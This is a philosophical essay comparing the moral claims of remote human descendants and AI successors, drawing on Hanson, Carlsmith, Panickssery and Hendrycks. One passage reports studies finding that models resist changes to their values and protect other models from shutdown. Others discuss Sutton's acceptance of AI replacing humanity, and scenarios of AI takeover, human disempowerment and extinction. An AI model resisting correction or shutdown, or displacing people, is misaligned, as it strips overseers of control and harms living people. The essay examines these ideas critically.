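The torture matters a great deal to Morton's example. The victims are children, presumably also our descendants, and their suffering counts whatever anyone values. So someone who doesn't care about shared values could side with the other species just to stop the torture. If helping one torturer flourish gives him one unit of welfare and takes three from children, then helping him does more harm than good, even though his own welfare still counts in full.

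Suppose instead that our descendants harm nobody but find music and friendship tedious, think us fools for caring about either, and devote their lives to an intricate game whose point we can't see. The unrelated species loves music and friendship as we do. If we could leave a planet to only one of the two, we might reasonably choose the music lovers. But it would be monstrous to help them exterminate our descendants, and their love of music would be a poor reason to save a thousand of them rather than a million of our descendants.

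The example also separates shared values from connectedness. Morton's descendants know enough about us to despise us, so some beliefs about our lives must have reached them. The other species may never have heard of us, and if its members arrived at their values independently, they have no psychological connection to us. Morton still sides with them over the more connected descendants. This supports the fourth step of the parity argument, that a lack of connectedness alone does not disqualify anyone, and suggests that the torturers' values and actions disqualify them, if anything does.

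Morton doesn't consider any of this science fiction. He expects that within a couple of centuries at most, there will be creatures as different from us as we are from the australopithecines, the small-brained relatives of humans who lived in Africa millions of years ago. If we could foresee an aggressive and ecologically reckless race with a lot of human DNA, he says, we should hesitate to leave it a planet suited to its way of life.

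Morton makes an allowance for beings who are wiser than we are. They might look after the planet and one another much better than we do, but they probably wouldn't share all our values, because they would have thought more deeply than we can about how to live. Morton thinks that if their values developed from ours, we should trust their judgement even where they disagree with our present opinions, and even make sacrifices to leave them a suitable world. He therefore needs some way to tell a development of our values from a departure.

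### Obligations that rest on a shared community

Related views predate Morton's. In "Obligations to Future Generations" (1972), the philosopher Martin Golding asks how people who don't exist yet could belong to our moral community, the group whose members have obligations to one another. Some moral communities arise from an explicit contract, and others from arrangements in which each member benefits from the efforts of the rest. Neither kind can include future people, because they can't bargain with us or do anything for us. Golding therefore appeals to our concern for their good, which presupposes that our idea of a good life would suit them.

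According to *Justice and Future Generations*, Golding held that we have obligations to future people because, and to the extent that, they are members of our moral community. On his view, these obligations weaken the further in the future people live, because we know less about what they will be like and how they will live, and our idea of a good life is less likely to be useful to them. The historian Katrina Forrester notes that when Golding was writing, political philosophers who considered the future focused mainly on the short term.

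*Justice and Future Generations* objects that Golding's account leads to an odd and undesirable form of relativism, but does not develop the objection. On Golding's account, a society of slaveholders might owe less to its descendants if they improved morally by abolishing slavery, because the society's idea of a good life would no longer suit them.

Avner de-Shalit, in *Why Posterity Matters*, bases obligations on what he calls a transgenerational community, which extends into both the past and the future. He points out that people already behave as if they belonged to one when they baptise their children, open parliaments with old ceremonies, and honour soldiers who died before most of the mourners were born. He argues that if a community is part of who we are, and we accept obligations to its living members, we should also accept obligations to its future members. In *Future generations,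 obligations to* (1998), he calls this communitarian approach perhaps the most plausible one available.

The philosopher Norman Care objected that we can't form a community with people who are unable to reciprocate, and that we feel no guilt when we fail them. De-Shalit answers that most writers on the environment express deep remorse about the burdens we are leaving to later generations. That is a fair reply to Care but weak evidence for a community, since people can also feel guilty about harming strangers.

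De-Shalit distinguishes two kinds of obligation to future people, only one of which weakens over time. Positive obligations, to provide people with goods and resources, are strong towards the next few generations but "fade away" for the very remote future. His reason is partly practical. People will listen if asked to share coal with those who live six or twelve generations from now, he says, but they will laugh if asked to share it with someone in the year 3993. But they may laugh only because we can plan so little for 3993, in which case their laughter is no evidence of how much that person matters.

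De-Shalit thinks that negative obligations to avoid causing enormous harm or death, for example through leaks from nuclear waste, remain strong at any distance. He says these obligations don't come from community, and compares them to the feeling of many Westerners that they should help starving people in Somalia, with whom they share no communal ties. So even a philosopher who bases our obligations to later generations on community keeps something very like baseline concern for people outside it.

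Lloyd reads de-Shalit as giving priority to nearer people only so far as nearness in time goes with membership of the same moral community. Nearness in time is thus a fallible proxy for moral similarity. De-Shalit requires members to be rational and free to criticise the community's values, change them or leave. He was writing about humans, but birth isn't one of these conditions. His theory might therefore count artificial minds in 2100 as members if they could meet the conditions and took part in our practices, and exclude humans in 3993 who did not.

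### Hanson's unaligned descendants

The economist Robin Hanson argues that human descendants are likely to fail a test of shared values whether or not anyone builds advanced AI. In writing about AI, an "aligned" system is one whose goals match what people want. Hanson's argument of 2023 applies the same standard to humans:

1. Human culture is very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
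2. Cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at a pace that roughly follows technological and economic change.
3. Technological and economic change will probably become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.
4. So our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour. They will be unaligned with us.

If cultural change also sped up fifty times, a decade would bring as much change as 500 years do now, and 20,000 years would bring as much as a million. Hanson adds that, if this happens soon enough, we will still be alive to meet our unaligned descendants, who may be in conflict with us and more powerful.

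The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the word "unaligned" suggests. Its third step is a forecast, and its fourth assumes that values will change as fast as technology, though values that depend on slow-changing traits such as attachment may not. Also, descendants whose religion and music seem strange to us may still be kind, so being different from us doesn't make them worthless by our standards.

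Hanson (2025) doesn't think changed descendants would be worthless, and he uses their case against people who fear AI. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that we can't tell from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, and that it will probably kill us to get it. Hanson says this argument proves too much, because natural selection and culture also shape minds in ways nobody can predict. By the same reasoning, we would have to expect any sufficiently changed descendants to be joyless killers.

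Hanson reports two replies. The first is that AIs might change faster than other descendants. He answers that cultural change should be fast too, and that it isn't clear why calendar time should matter rather than how much the creatures have experienced. The second is that human desires are less pliable than those of AIs. Hanson sees much less difference, because he thinks culture makes humans very pliable, and he suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares underrate culture relative to DNA. The case for parity in values largely depends on who is right about this.

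### Whether AIs are literally our descendants

Hanson claims in Quillette that AIs are literally our descendants. His claim depends on a broad sense of "genes", meaning whatever parts of a person code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. He says most human "genes" in this sense have been cultural for at least the last ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things such as laughter, friendship, law and inquiry. In his view, if AIs pass these tendencies on to the AIs they help build, they will carry on our lineage.

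He compares hostility to future AIs to refusing to let anyone leave Earth in case "space people" one day outnumber and kill those who stayed behind. Before anyone lives in space, space people are only one of the kinds of descendants we might have, so there is no rival group to resist. He adds that natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, even very different ones.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson says he means the word literally. In general Darwinian theory, he says, a thing's descendants are later things that it causes to resemble it and to have a similar tendency to cause more of their kind. If you kick some pebbles and they knock other pebbles in the same direction, the second set are technically descendants, though not valuable ones, because they share few features with you and soon stop. Novels that imitate yours are also descendants. He thinks the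 descendants most worth supporting are those that inherit more of our features, need our help more, do less harm to our other descendants, and are more likely to spread widely.

One reader replied under the post that stretching the word "descendant" does not give anyone a reason to care about the things it now covers. That seems right, because if pebbles can be descendants, descent can't be what gives a being a moral claim. Being favoured by natural selection can't be either, since selection has also favoured male lions that kill their rivals' cubs. Hanson's own ranking of descendants depends partly on what they inherit and whom they harm, which is much closer to Morton's test than to ancestry.

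### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants Hanson's forecast for the sake of argument. He supposes that even without AI, human values would drift until future humans resembled "paperclippers", hypothetical AIs that want only to turn everything into paper clips. The world these humans made would have no value from our point of view. Carlsmith says that anyone who wants the future to have value would then have a reason to exert more control over it.

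Hanson's comparison was meant to make AI successors look more acceptable, but at most it makes human successors look worse. A driver who learns that both bridges out of town are unsafe has no reason to feel better about the one she was avoiding, and she should ask whether anyone can repair either.

Carlsmith defends this kind of influence against several objections. It can leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection, so it need not fix today's opinions in place. It also isn't always brainwashing. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, a paperclipper. If you divert the boulder towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally. He adds that current AI training is more troubling in this respect, because it doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch.

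Another objection is that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. If we carelessly filled the future with beings devoted to maximising suffering, they would also be glad that we hadn't exercised more control, but their gratitude would be no evidence that we had acted well. He thinks we should instead ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they hadn't controlled us.

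Carlsmith uses the example of Aristotle, who defended slavery. On one traditional view, Aristotle would come to agree with us if we explained to him why nobody is by nature another person's property, so preventing later people from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. As Carlsmith reads him, Hanson holds that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and that we should still leave the future alone, as they did. If both were true, we could expect to be horrified by our own descendants, even on reflection, and Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

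Carlsmith says that he feels some discomfort about controlling the values of future humans, and that people who want to align AI should feel it too. His reply concerns only whether the future would be good. Whether a successor would kill the people already here is a separate problem, and humans with odd values might still leave their elders in peace.

Hanson is less opposed to steering than the exchange suggests. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, excerpted in Panickssery (2023), he says that central powers strong enough to control change worldwide may be worth considering, though he doesn't think AI is the fundamental problem. By 2024 he was saying that drift among humans scared him, according to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, which summarises one of his talks. He argued that there is less selection between cultures now because the world has far fewer separate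 ones and less famine and war.

### Change that earlier people would endorse

If Aristotle would accept abolition once he understood the reasons against slavery, then it is a change he would endorse on reflection. If he would still reject it after hearing every argument and correcting every false belief, then it is value drift from his point of view, even though we approve of it.

The cause of a change in values doesn't determine whether the change is drift. Suppose slavery disappeared from some society because machines made it unprofitable, and moral arguments persuaded hardly anyone. The founders of that society might still endorse the result if someone explained it to them. So even if Hanson is right that technology and competition have driven most changes in values, it doesn't follow that most of them were drift. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks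 or earlier hunter-gatherers would be by the present world if they thought it through.

This gives Morton a way to identify the wiser beings he would trust. Their values are developments of ours if we would accept them after enough thought. But we have to judge before we've done that thinking, and our first reaction is unreliable. An Athenian who trusted his immediate horror at a society without slaves would have opposed people he should have helped.

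Reflection may also lead people to different values. In his next essay, Carlsmith compares people who want as much happiness as possible with people who care only about preventing suffering. They agree about most ordinary choices, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would prefer it empty. He considers it a strong and so far undefended assumption that most humans would converge if they reflected. If they wouldn't, "our values" doesn't refer to a single standard for judging a successor.

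Some people believe that value is fragile, meaning that a powerful being with slightly wrong goals would produce a worthless future. Carlsmith points out that, taken to its extreme, this view would require each of us to regard everyone else as a paperclipper and to distrust even our own later selves, because reading a book or falling in love can change what a person cares about. He doesn't attribute this extreme version to Yudkowsky, and nobody would want to live by it. But a test strict enough to rule out every AI successor for small differences in values would also rule out remote descendants and most people alive today.

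### Whether shared values break the tie

A doctor with one dose of medicine and two dying strangers shouldn't favor the one who shares her views on art and politics. Their pain and deaths matter equally. Shared values become relevant when she has to choose someone to run the hospital after her, because that person's values will affect every later patient.

If remote descendants or artificial minds can suffer, their suffering counts just as much whether or not they share our values. But their values do give us a reason to prefer one group over the other to decide what happens to everyone else. AI successors would be making those decisions, so bad values could be the further defect that the fifth step of the parity argument requires.

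But humans, like machines, can have bad values. In Morton's case the humans have them and the strangers don't. If we swapped the two groups' values, his reasoning would favour the descendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote descendants have a 50% chance of holding values we would endorse on reflection, and AI successors have a 20% chance. We would then have a good reason to prefer the descendants. The numbers could easily be reversed if people could shape machine values reliably while human cultures changed as fast as Hanson expects.

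*Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, argues that human-directed futures probably vary dramatically in value, even if they resemble one another far more than they resemble AI-directed ones. A future run by Morton's torturers, for example, would be human-directed. Such variation challenges the assumption, common among people who favour descendants, that humans would at least stay within a familiar range.

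Morton's allowance for wiser beings also affects what kind of machine we should want. A Forethought newsletter essay argues that we should aim for the right kind of handover of important decisions to AIs, and distinguishes AIs that roughly mirror human values from AIs that philosophise deeply and carefully. A machine built in ancient Athens to mirror the citizens' values would have kept slavery. One that reasoned carefully might have abolished slavery, but might also have reached conclusions the citizens would have rejected however long they reflected.

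## AI successors in this century

The parity argument is a reply to the objection that AI successors lack psychological connectedness to us. That claim is probably false for some kinds of machine, because what an AI successor shared with us would depend on how people made it.

### What four kinds of successor would keep

A brain emulation would start as a copy of a person's mind. Parfit allowed psychological connections to have any cause, so an accurate emulation would be about as connected to its original as a person is to herself the day before. But this would preserve only the people who were uploaded. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded. The magazine predicts that the rich would prevent everyone else from doing the same. If one million of eight billion people were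 uploaded, only one person in 8,000 would carry their own memories forward, and everyone else would survive only in what those million remembered of them.

The Nation also predicts that uploaded minds will share memories and traits so freely that they merge into a single hive. If a million of them then seemed to remember one woman's wedding as their own, these would count as memories in the wider senses that Parfit defined, even though the woman might no longer exist as a separate person.

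Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a vast amount of human writing. Their vocabulary and most of their information come from us. If a machine can have beliefs, many of a model's beliefs derive from ours through a chain of texts, much as a student's do. But a model has no memories of our lives. It can state that Samuel Pepys buried his cheese only in the way that someone who has read his diary can, without remembering the event.

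Whether such systems share our values is harder to establish. A model that predicts moral talk well must represent our moral concepts in some form, but it may not care about them, just as an anthropologist can explain the rules of a blood feud without wanting anybody killed. Hendrycks cites three recent studies of what models prefer. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models have more coherent preferences and resist arbitrary changes to their values. Ren and colleagues (2026) found that models distinguish states that are better for them from states that are worse, and choose accordingly. Potter and colleagues (2026) found that models favour systems with traits like their own and act to protect other models from being shut down.

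Together these findings suggest that current models have something like values, but they don't show that those values match human ones. A cruel agent can have coherent preferences, and a system that resists changes to its values will keep bad ones as firmly as good ones. Protecting one's own kind is a very human trait, but a machine that protected other machines for that reason would give us little comfort. All three studies also concern present systems, which may be a poor guide to whatever could replace us in fifty years.

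In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose building humanoid robots as successors that would carry on our most important characteristics, learning them by imitation. These successors should at least be conscious or rational and have the best human qualities. Since people might disagree about which qualities to pass on, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that an algorithm could choose.

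Robots that kept our kindness without our envy might be better than we are, but they would be less connected to us, because the psychological connections Parfit describes include bad traits as well as good ones. Robots might also imitate our feelings without having them, as an actor can with grief.

The remaining kind of successor is an optimiser that pursues some goal and is indifferent to us. Alexandre Erler borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), his commentary on Lavazza and Vilaça. A powerful system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives all of humanity cancer so that it has enough patients to study.

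Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that even an AI that wiped us out might be a "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it and it would incorporate much of what they had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and then had both good and bad descendants. Erler replies that a system designed purely as a tool is unlikely to have the qualities they hope for in an heir. There is some truth in both views, because an optimiser might keep every book we wrote, speak every language and share more of our beliefs than remote descendants will, yet share none of our values.

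The table compares the four kinds, as they might be in 2100, with humans at the same date and with remote descendants. An asterisk marks conjecture.

| Group | Memory of our time | Language | Values | Continuity with us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in 2100 | Some people remember it, and many records survive* | Ours, slightly changed* | Mostly recognisable* | Unbroken* |
| Emulations of human brains | The memories of those who were scanned* | Ours* | Those of the originals, at least at first* | Strong for the originals, if the copies are accurate* |
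| Systems trained on human writing | Records only | Ours today, perhaps others later* | Partly ours, perhaps* | Through texts and training, without an overlapping chain from any one mind |
| Machines built to carry on human traits | Records, and perhaps imitations of memories* | Ours* | Those that somebody selected* | Depends on how faithfully they copy us* |
| Indifferent optimiser | Records, if they are useful to it* | Understands ours* | None of ours* | Broken* |
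| Remote descendants | None, apart from archives or backups* | Unrelated to ours* | Pain, attachment and play may survive, and little else is predictable* | Unbroken, through daily overlaps* |

Humans in 2100 are at least as psychologically connected to us as any kind of machine, except that emulations share more of our memories. But most of the machines share more of our memories and language than remote descendants do. If connectedness determines how much a being matters, as the discounting reading holds, machines in 2100 that could be harmed or benefited might matter more than our descendants in a million years. Few people who raise the objection from connectedness would welcome this result.

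### The people a handover would displace

The parity argument compares AI successors with distant human descendants, but the two groups would live at very different times. A handover to AI in 2060 would displace today's children and their children, and we are strongly connected to them. In the earlier model, if all links fade with a half-life of 1,000 years, humanity would keep about 98% of its connectedness to us in 2060 and 95% in 2100. An AI successor that took over by then should therefore be compared with people who share nearly everything with us.

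Nobody alive a million years from now is likely to be closely connected to us, so we would gain no connectedness by preferring someone else to our remote descendants. This is why their lack of connectedness troubles us less. It also gives an opponent of AI successors a better objection, which is that they would replace people who have a great deal in common with us, rather than simply that they have too little in common with us themselves.

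The timing objection would also apply to human newcomers. Suppose that humans from a million years in the future travelled back to 2060 and took control of the Earth. We would object on our children's behalf, and it would hardly matter that the invaders were also our descendants.

The parity argument also leaves out everyone who would live between now and then. About 40,000 generations separate us from remote descendants. With the same half-life, the combined connectedness of these generations to us equals that of about 57 fully connected generations, and people born in the next 5,000 years account for 97% of it. On the discounting reading, ending the human line this century would lose nearly all 57, while ending it 5,000 years from now would lose fewer than two. So even someone who cared only about connectedness could consider a handover this century a disaster and be untroubled by one in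 the distant future.

However, people living 5,000 years from now will presumably be strongly connected to their own children, so they may not share that calm and can raise the timing objection themselves.

This is compatible with the fourth step of the parity argument, that lack of connectedness alone disqualifies nobody, and it supplies the kind of further consideration that the fifth step requires. On the mixed view, our children have a large extra claim on us, like the one kinship gives them, while the machines' welfare would have only the baseline weight that any stranger's has. We would therefore have strong reason to prevent the handover, but it would still be wrong to mistreat the machines.

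### Gradual change and consent

A defender of AI successors can reply that a handover needn't displace anyone. Machines might take over slowly while people live out their lives and choose to have fewer children.

Low birth rates can't bring about a full handover to AI quickly. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or more than 800 years, to dwindle to one. Even if births stopped next year, most of today's children would still be alive in 2070. Any full handover within the next few decades would therefore require living people to die early or lose control while they are still alive.

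A slow handover over several centuries is more promising, but slowness alone is not enough. In *why i am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery (2025) argues against AI successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity or that we should be content if it did. She accepts extremely gradual improvement, provided that each generation produces and endorses the next and nobody is replaced at any particular moment. Chimps evolving into humans would meet this condition, although in fact the two species share an ancestor. She contrasts this with a case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

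The llamas could do this over a thousand years and without violence. The problem is that the chimps have no say in it and the llamas are not their descendants.

Panickssery concedes that she might accept digital descendants if someone uploaded her and her family and simulated their lives and evolution at enormous speed. The simulation would have to be accurate, and the lives inside it would have to be equally real. Every life along the way would also have to be simulated in full, because she values her children whether or not they produce grandchildren.

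Consent would remove some of the wrong. If a woman freely gives a machine control of her company, the machine hasn't taken it from her. But she can't consent for her neighbours. If a referendum on a handover passed with 80% of the vote, a fifth of the voters and every child would still face a handover they had not chosen. Governments do make irreversible decisions on behalf of children, so this can't be a complete objection. A handover is unusual because it could remove every way those children might later change course.

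People could also lose control gradually without consenting. Hendrycks warns that humans might stand by while economic forces erode their influence. A hospital might reasonably let a machine schedule operations, and a ministry might reasonably let one draft its budget. After thousands of such decisions, people might no longer run anything important, even though nobody had proposed this.

Even if each generation really consents to a small change in the next, the first might have been horrified by the last, because endorsement, like strong connectedness, isn't transitive. Panickssery says she might edit herself, gene by gene, into a very remote descendant if she could reflect on each step and endorse it. By the end, though, the person endorsing the steps would have changed too. Similarly, a man may be glad at forty of everything that changed him since he was twenty, even if he spent those years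 doing things his younger self would have fought to prevent.

This limit applies equally to distant descendants, whom no living person can approve in advance. We can still ask whether the people living through a proposed handover would be allowed to refuse it.

### How quickly the machines might change

We can't infer much about how connected later AI successors will be to us from how connected the first one is when it takes over. If machines replaced themselves every year, they would go through as many generations in 40,000 years as humans will in a million, and if they did so every month, it would take only about 3,300 years. This comparison is rough because each generation of machines may not change as much as a human generation does.

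Emulations face the same problem within a single life. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would experience a thousand years in the first calendar year after its scan. Unless somebody protected its memory, it would then have almost no psychological connection left to its original, just as Methuselah would have almost none to his younger self at the end of his life.

Developers can also change a machine all at once. Hendrycks counts an update as growth if it adds abilities while keeping the system's character and memories, and as destruction followed by replacement if it overwrites them. A company could hand power to a system that closely resembled us and release a very different version within a year.

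But machines might change far less than people do. A program can make an exact copy of itself, which no parent can, and old versions could in principle keep running as long as someone maintained the hardware. Humans can survive for a million years only by having children, who will have new ideas. So an AI lineage might lose its connectedness to us within a decade or preserve it longer than any human line would. I see no good basis yet for saying which is more likely.

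### Harm to people who are alive now

The simplest objection to many AI successors is that they might kill us. Killing people is wrong even if those who replace them are happy, and however much the killers have in common with their victims. For example, if a human army exterminated its neighbours and settled their land, the happy families it raised there would not excuse the killing.

Some prominent researchers seem less troubled by the prospect. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces part of an interview with Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

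One can agree with him about DNA and still object that the victims would have plans, friends and a wish to go on living, which would give them a claim not to be killed whatever their cells were made of. The comparison with children also fails here. Parents don't want a switch that kills their son, but they would want somebody to stop him if he set out to murder the neighbours.

Disempowerment is a lesser harm, but it would leave people dependent on the goodwill of machines, with no way to correct a mistake. Hendrycks gives two reasons to hope that machines would still treat us well. First, AIs that had shared long histories with particular people would have an interest in defending them, since on his view part of the AIs' identity would live on in those people. Second, even the most advanced AI will soon be obsolete, so an AI that discarded weaker partners would support a practice that could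 later be used against it.

The first reason depends on machines having stronger ties to people than to one another. The finding that models protect one another from shutdown suggests that building such ties may take effort. The second reason depends on the AI expecting to become weak, and an AI that could keep upgrading itself might not expect this.

Lavazza and Vilaça avoid the objection from harm in their main scenario. They regard human extinction as a great evil and want the robots as insurance, in case climate change or an incurable virus is already killing everyone. They think the plan would suit only a slowly developing threat, unless people had built some successors beforehand and kept them ready. In this scenario the alternative to AI successors is nobody at all. The timing objection doesn't apply either, because our grandchildren would not be alive even if the robots were never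 built.

Erler worries that people who prepare for extinction in this way might accept it too quickly, and that the money would do more good spent on prevention. He also sees a problem with using the plan against a rogue AI. Robots capable of defeating such a system would already have to be safe and powerful, so they could probably have saved us. Still, he grants that refusing to consider a fallback could be irresponsible, because prevention might fail.

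### Successors without experiences

An AI successor might be closely connected to us yet have no inner life. As Erler explains, psychological continuity links states such as beliefs, desires and memories, which some philosophers define entirely by what they do. On that definition, an unconscious machine could have them. A person whose mind continued in the machine might then survive as what Erler, following Lavazza and Vilaça, calls an AI zombie. If some good things in life, such as knowledge or achievement, don't depend on experience, this survival could even be good for that person.

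Erler thinks these assumptions are doubtful, and that such a life would be worth little even if they were true. He asks how many of us would accept extra years as sleepwalkers, unaware of anything we did, even if we wrote a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, advancing science and culture without any conscious observer. It isn't clear to him that such a world would contain much of value.

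His sleepwalker example is a persuasive test of what we would choose for ourselves, but a somewhat weaker test of what has value, because people who picture a sleepwalker may also picture someone confused or cut off from friends. But if welfare requires experience, the conclusion holds without the example, because a being without experience can't be harmed or benefited, however much of our memory and character it carries.

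Lavazza and Vilaça are less strict. They ask that our heirs be conscious "or rational", and they suggest that unconscious successors could still preserve human knowledge for visitors from elsewhere in the universe. Such machines would be valuable to those visitors as a library is, which gives us a reason to build an archive but hardly any reason to hand over the Earth to it.

Consciousness is an important reason to treat AI successors and remote descendants differently, because we can be much more confident that the descendants will be conscious. They will inherit brains that evolved from ours, so they will almost certainly have experiences unless somebody engineers consciousness away. Nobody has comparable evidence about machines. An emulation would at least reproduce the organisation of a conscious brain, but a system trained on human writing would talk about pain and joy whether or not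 it felt either.

The objection would not apply to any machines that we had good reason to think conscious. Erler says that a world of conscious AIs that had inherited our better qualities would be much less open to question. He thinks Lavazza and Vilaça's argument should lead people to ask how anyone could build a conscious system, whether it would be right to try, and how we might test for consciousness.

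### Preferring humans because they are human

Panickssery's main objection to AI successors would apply even if the machines were conscious, kind and harmless. She says in *why i am not a successionist* that she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family to random people with similar traits. She would not kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She agrees that a definition of moral value that counts only biological humans would be hard to justify, but she rejects the demand that people give up their preference and choose their own extinction.

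Her reason is agent-relative, like a mother's reason to favour her son. It doesn't rely on connectedness, and she doesn't deny that machines could have moral claims. She accepts that it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs, but she expects most people to share her wish for the species to continue.

One reader who replied to her post doesn't think we should endorse a preference merely because it is innate, since he has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. Another answers that the comparison is poor, because the urge to hurt people undermines our other aims, while a fondness for humans doesn't have to. The first reader replies that a fondness for humans can undermine them too. He also wants joy and variety in the world, and a preference for humans that left no room for conscious machines would sacrifice both.

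He seems right that the fact that a tendency is innate doesn't show whether it is justified. But his example doesn't count against partiality in general, which most people endorse after thinking about it. A father who thinks carefully about why he favours his daughter usually still favours her.

The same reader suggests that people, who can love those who are not their kin, might build machines they love as much as grandchildren. He would want to meet such a successor first and feel what he feels when he watches a child play and learn. If many people came to feel this way, a preference for one's own kind might stop favouring humans. But affection is unreliable evidence that a machine is conscious or good, because a company could design it to be lovable without making it either.

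Another reader argues that a properly aligned AI would replace humanity only if that were right, and that it would start from a world that already has humans in it. Panickssery answers that her wish for descendants may have nothing to do with what is right in that sense, so an AI that did the right thing could still thwart that wish. Humans could thwart it too, since, as one reader suggests, most people might come to see having an unenhanced child as a form of abuse after enough reflection. Favouring humans as such would not help her then, because the people who stopped her from having ordinary grandchildren would be human.

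One proposal is to divide the universe between people with ordinary attachments, who would keep everything within a billion light years, and people with impartial, far-reaching ambitions, who would have the rest. If we could reach about ten billion light years, as someone estimates in reply, the first group would have roughly a thousandth of the volume, still far more than they could use. One objector points out that ordinary people don't want to risk everything they care about for a small chance of somebody else's utopia. They would face that risk before the division, which would happen after powerful AI existed.

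Sigal Samuel defends a similar partiality in a 2026 article for Vox, which she discussed on the podcast The Gray Area. Successionists often say that more intelligent beings would be more valuable than we are. She replies that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a speciesist because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. If Samuel is right, no one has the viewpoint from which Page was asking Musk to judge humanity.

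In her reply, she explains why humans need not step aside for something cleverer. But conscious machines would be valuable to themselves, just as humans are, so her argument doesn't justify ignoring them.

Samuel opposes replacement, but she agrees with the successionists that we can't expect human beings to look the same in a thousand years, let alone a million. She finds that traditional humanism has no good way to decide which technological changes to embrace or refuse. Opponents of the parity argument are in a similar position. They accept that remote descendants will be very unlike us, so they can't reject a successor merely for being different, and they need some other account of how change differs from replacement. Panickssery offers one such account, in which each generation must come from the last and endorse what follows, conditions that an emulated family might satisfy but a human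 conqueror would not.

### Concern for a shared pattern

Hendrycks tries to define the measure of moral concern so that it counts against replacement. The identity pattern in his formula can belong to a whole community and include its laws, memories and relationships. In a simplified version, everyone who carries a piece of the pattern gets an equal share of the credit for it.

He applies this to a version of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. One world contains a billion humans with joyful lives, and another contains a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. The AIs have more total wellbeing, so a utilitarian who counts only the total must prefer their world.

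To see how Hendrycks's measure changes the result, suppose that each human has 10 units of wellbeing, and that half of the human community's pattern is common things the AIs also have, such as language, while the other half is private memories and local history they don't have. These numbers are invented. The last row adds a case in which the AIs are very happy.

| Population | Total wellbeing | Wellbeing weighted by connectedness |
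|---|---|---|
| A billion humans at 10 units | 10 billion | 10 |
| The same humans and 100 trillion AIs at 0.1 | 10.01 trillion | 5.05 |
| Only the AIs, at 0.1 | 10 trillion | 0.05 |
| Only the AIs, at 30 | 3,000 trillion | 15 |

Replacing humanity with barely contented machines now looks terrible, as Hendrycks intends. Making more of them doesn't help, because more machines would share the same total credit.

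The second row is harder to accept. The humans are as well off as before, and the machines' lives are worth living, but the score falls by almost half because the rule assigns the machines most of the credit for the common features. Adding human children who were somewhat less happy than average could lower the score in the same way. The rule also treats a thousand exact copies of a man in pain as no worse for his pattern than the man alone.

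The measure also doesn't always prevent replacement. Machines that carried half of our pattern would outscore us if they had more than twice our wellbeing. If they carried only 1% of it, they would need more than a hundred times as much. Hendrycks imagines a "utility monster" that feels pleasure thousands of times more intense than ours. He thinks the mayor of Chicago should not sell the city's parks to build it, because it has no connection to the city. But a machine trained on Chicago's newspapers and council minutes would have some connection to the city, and with pleasure that intense, even a slight connection would be enough for the measure to favor building it.

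Applied to the parity argument, the theory implies that neither remote descendants nor AI successors count for a fixed amount. An AI assistant that had shared thirty years of a family's life might count for more than a human born a million years from now. A system that served everybody in the same way would count for very little. Hendrycks therefore wants AIs to join society through particular roles and relationships, and would restrict their autonomy until they had done so. He thinks this would let a community grow without erasing what it already was.

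This would only partly address the timing objection. A society that admitted machines slowly, and let them form real friendships and share its history, might contain no humans after several centuries. If the machines carried enough of the community's pattern and were happy enough, this outcome could count as acceptable under Hendrycks's formula. Panickssery would still object, unless the machines had also come from humans and the generations in between had endorsed them.
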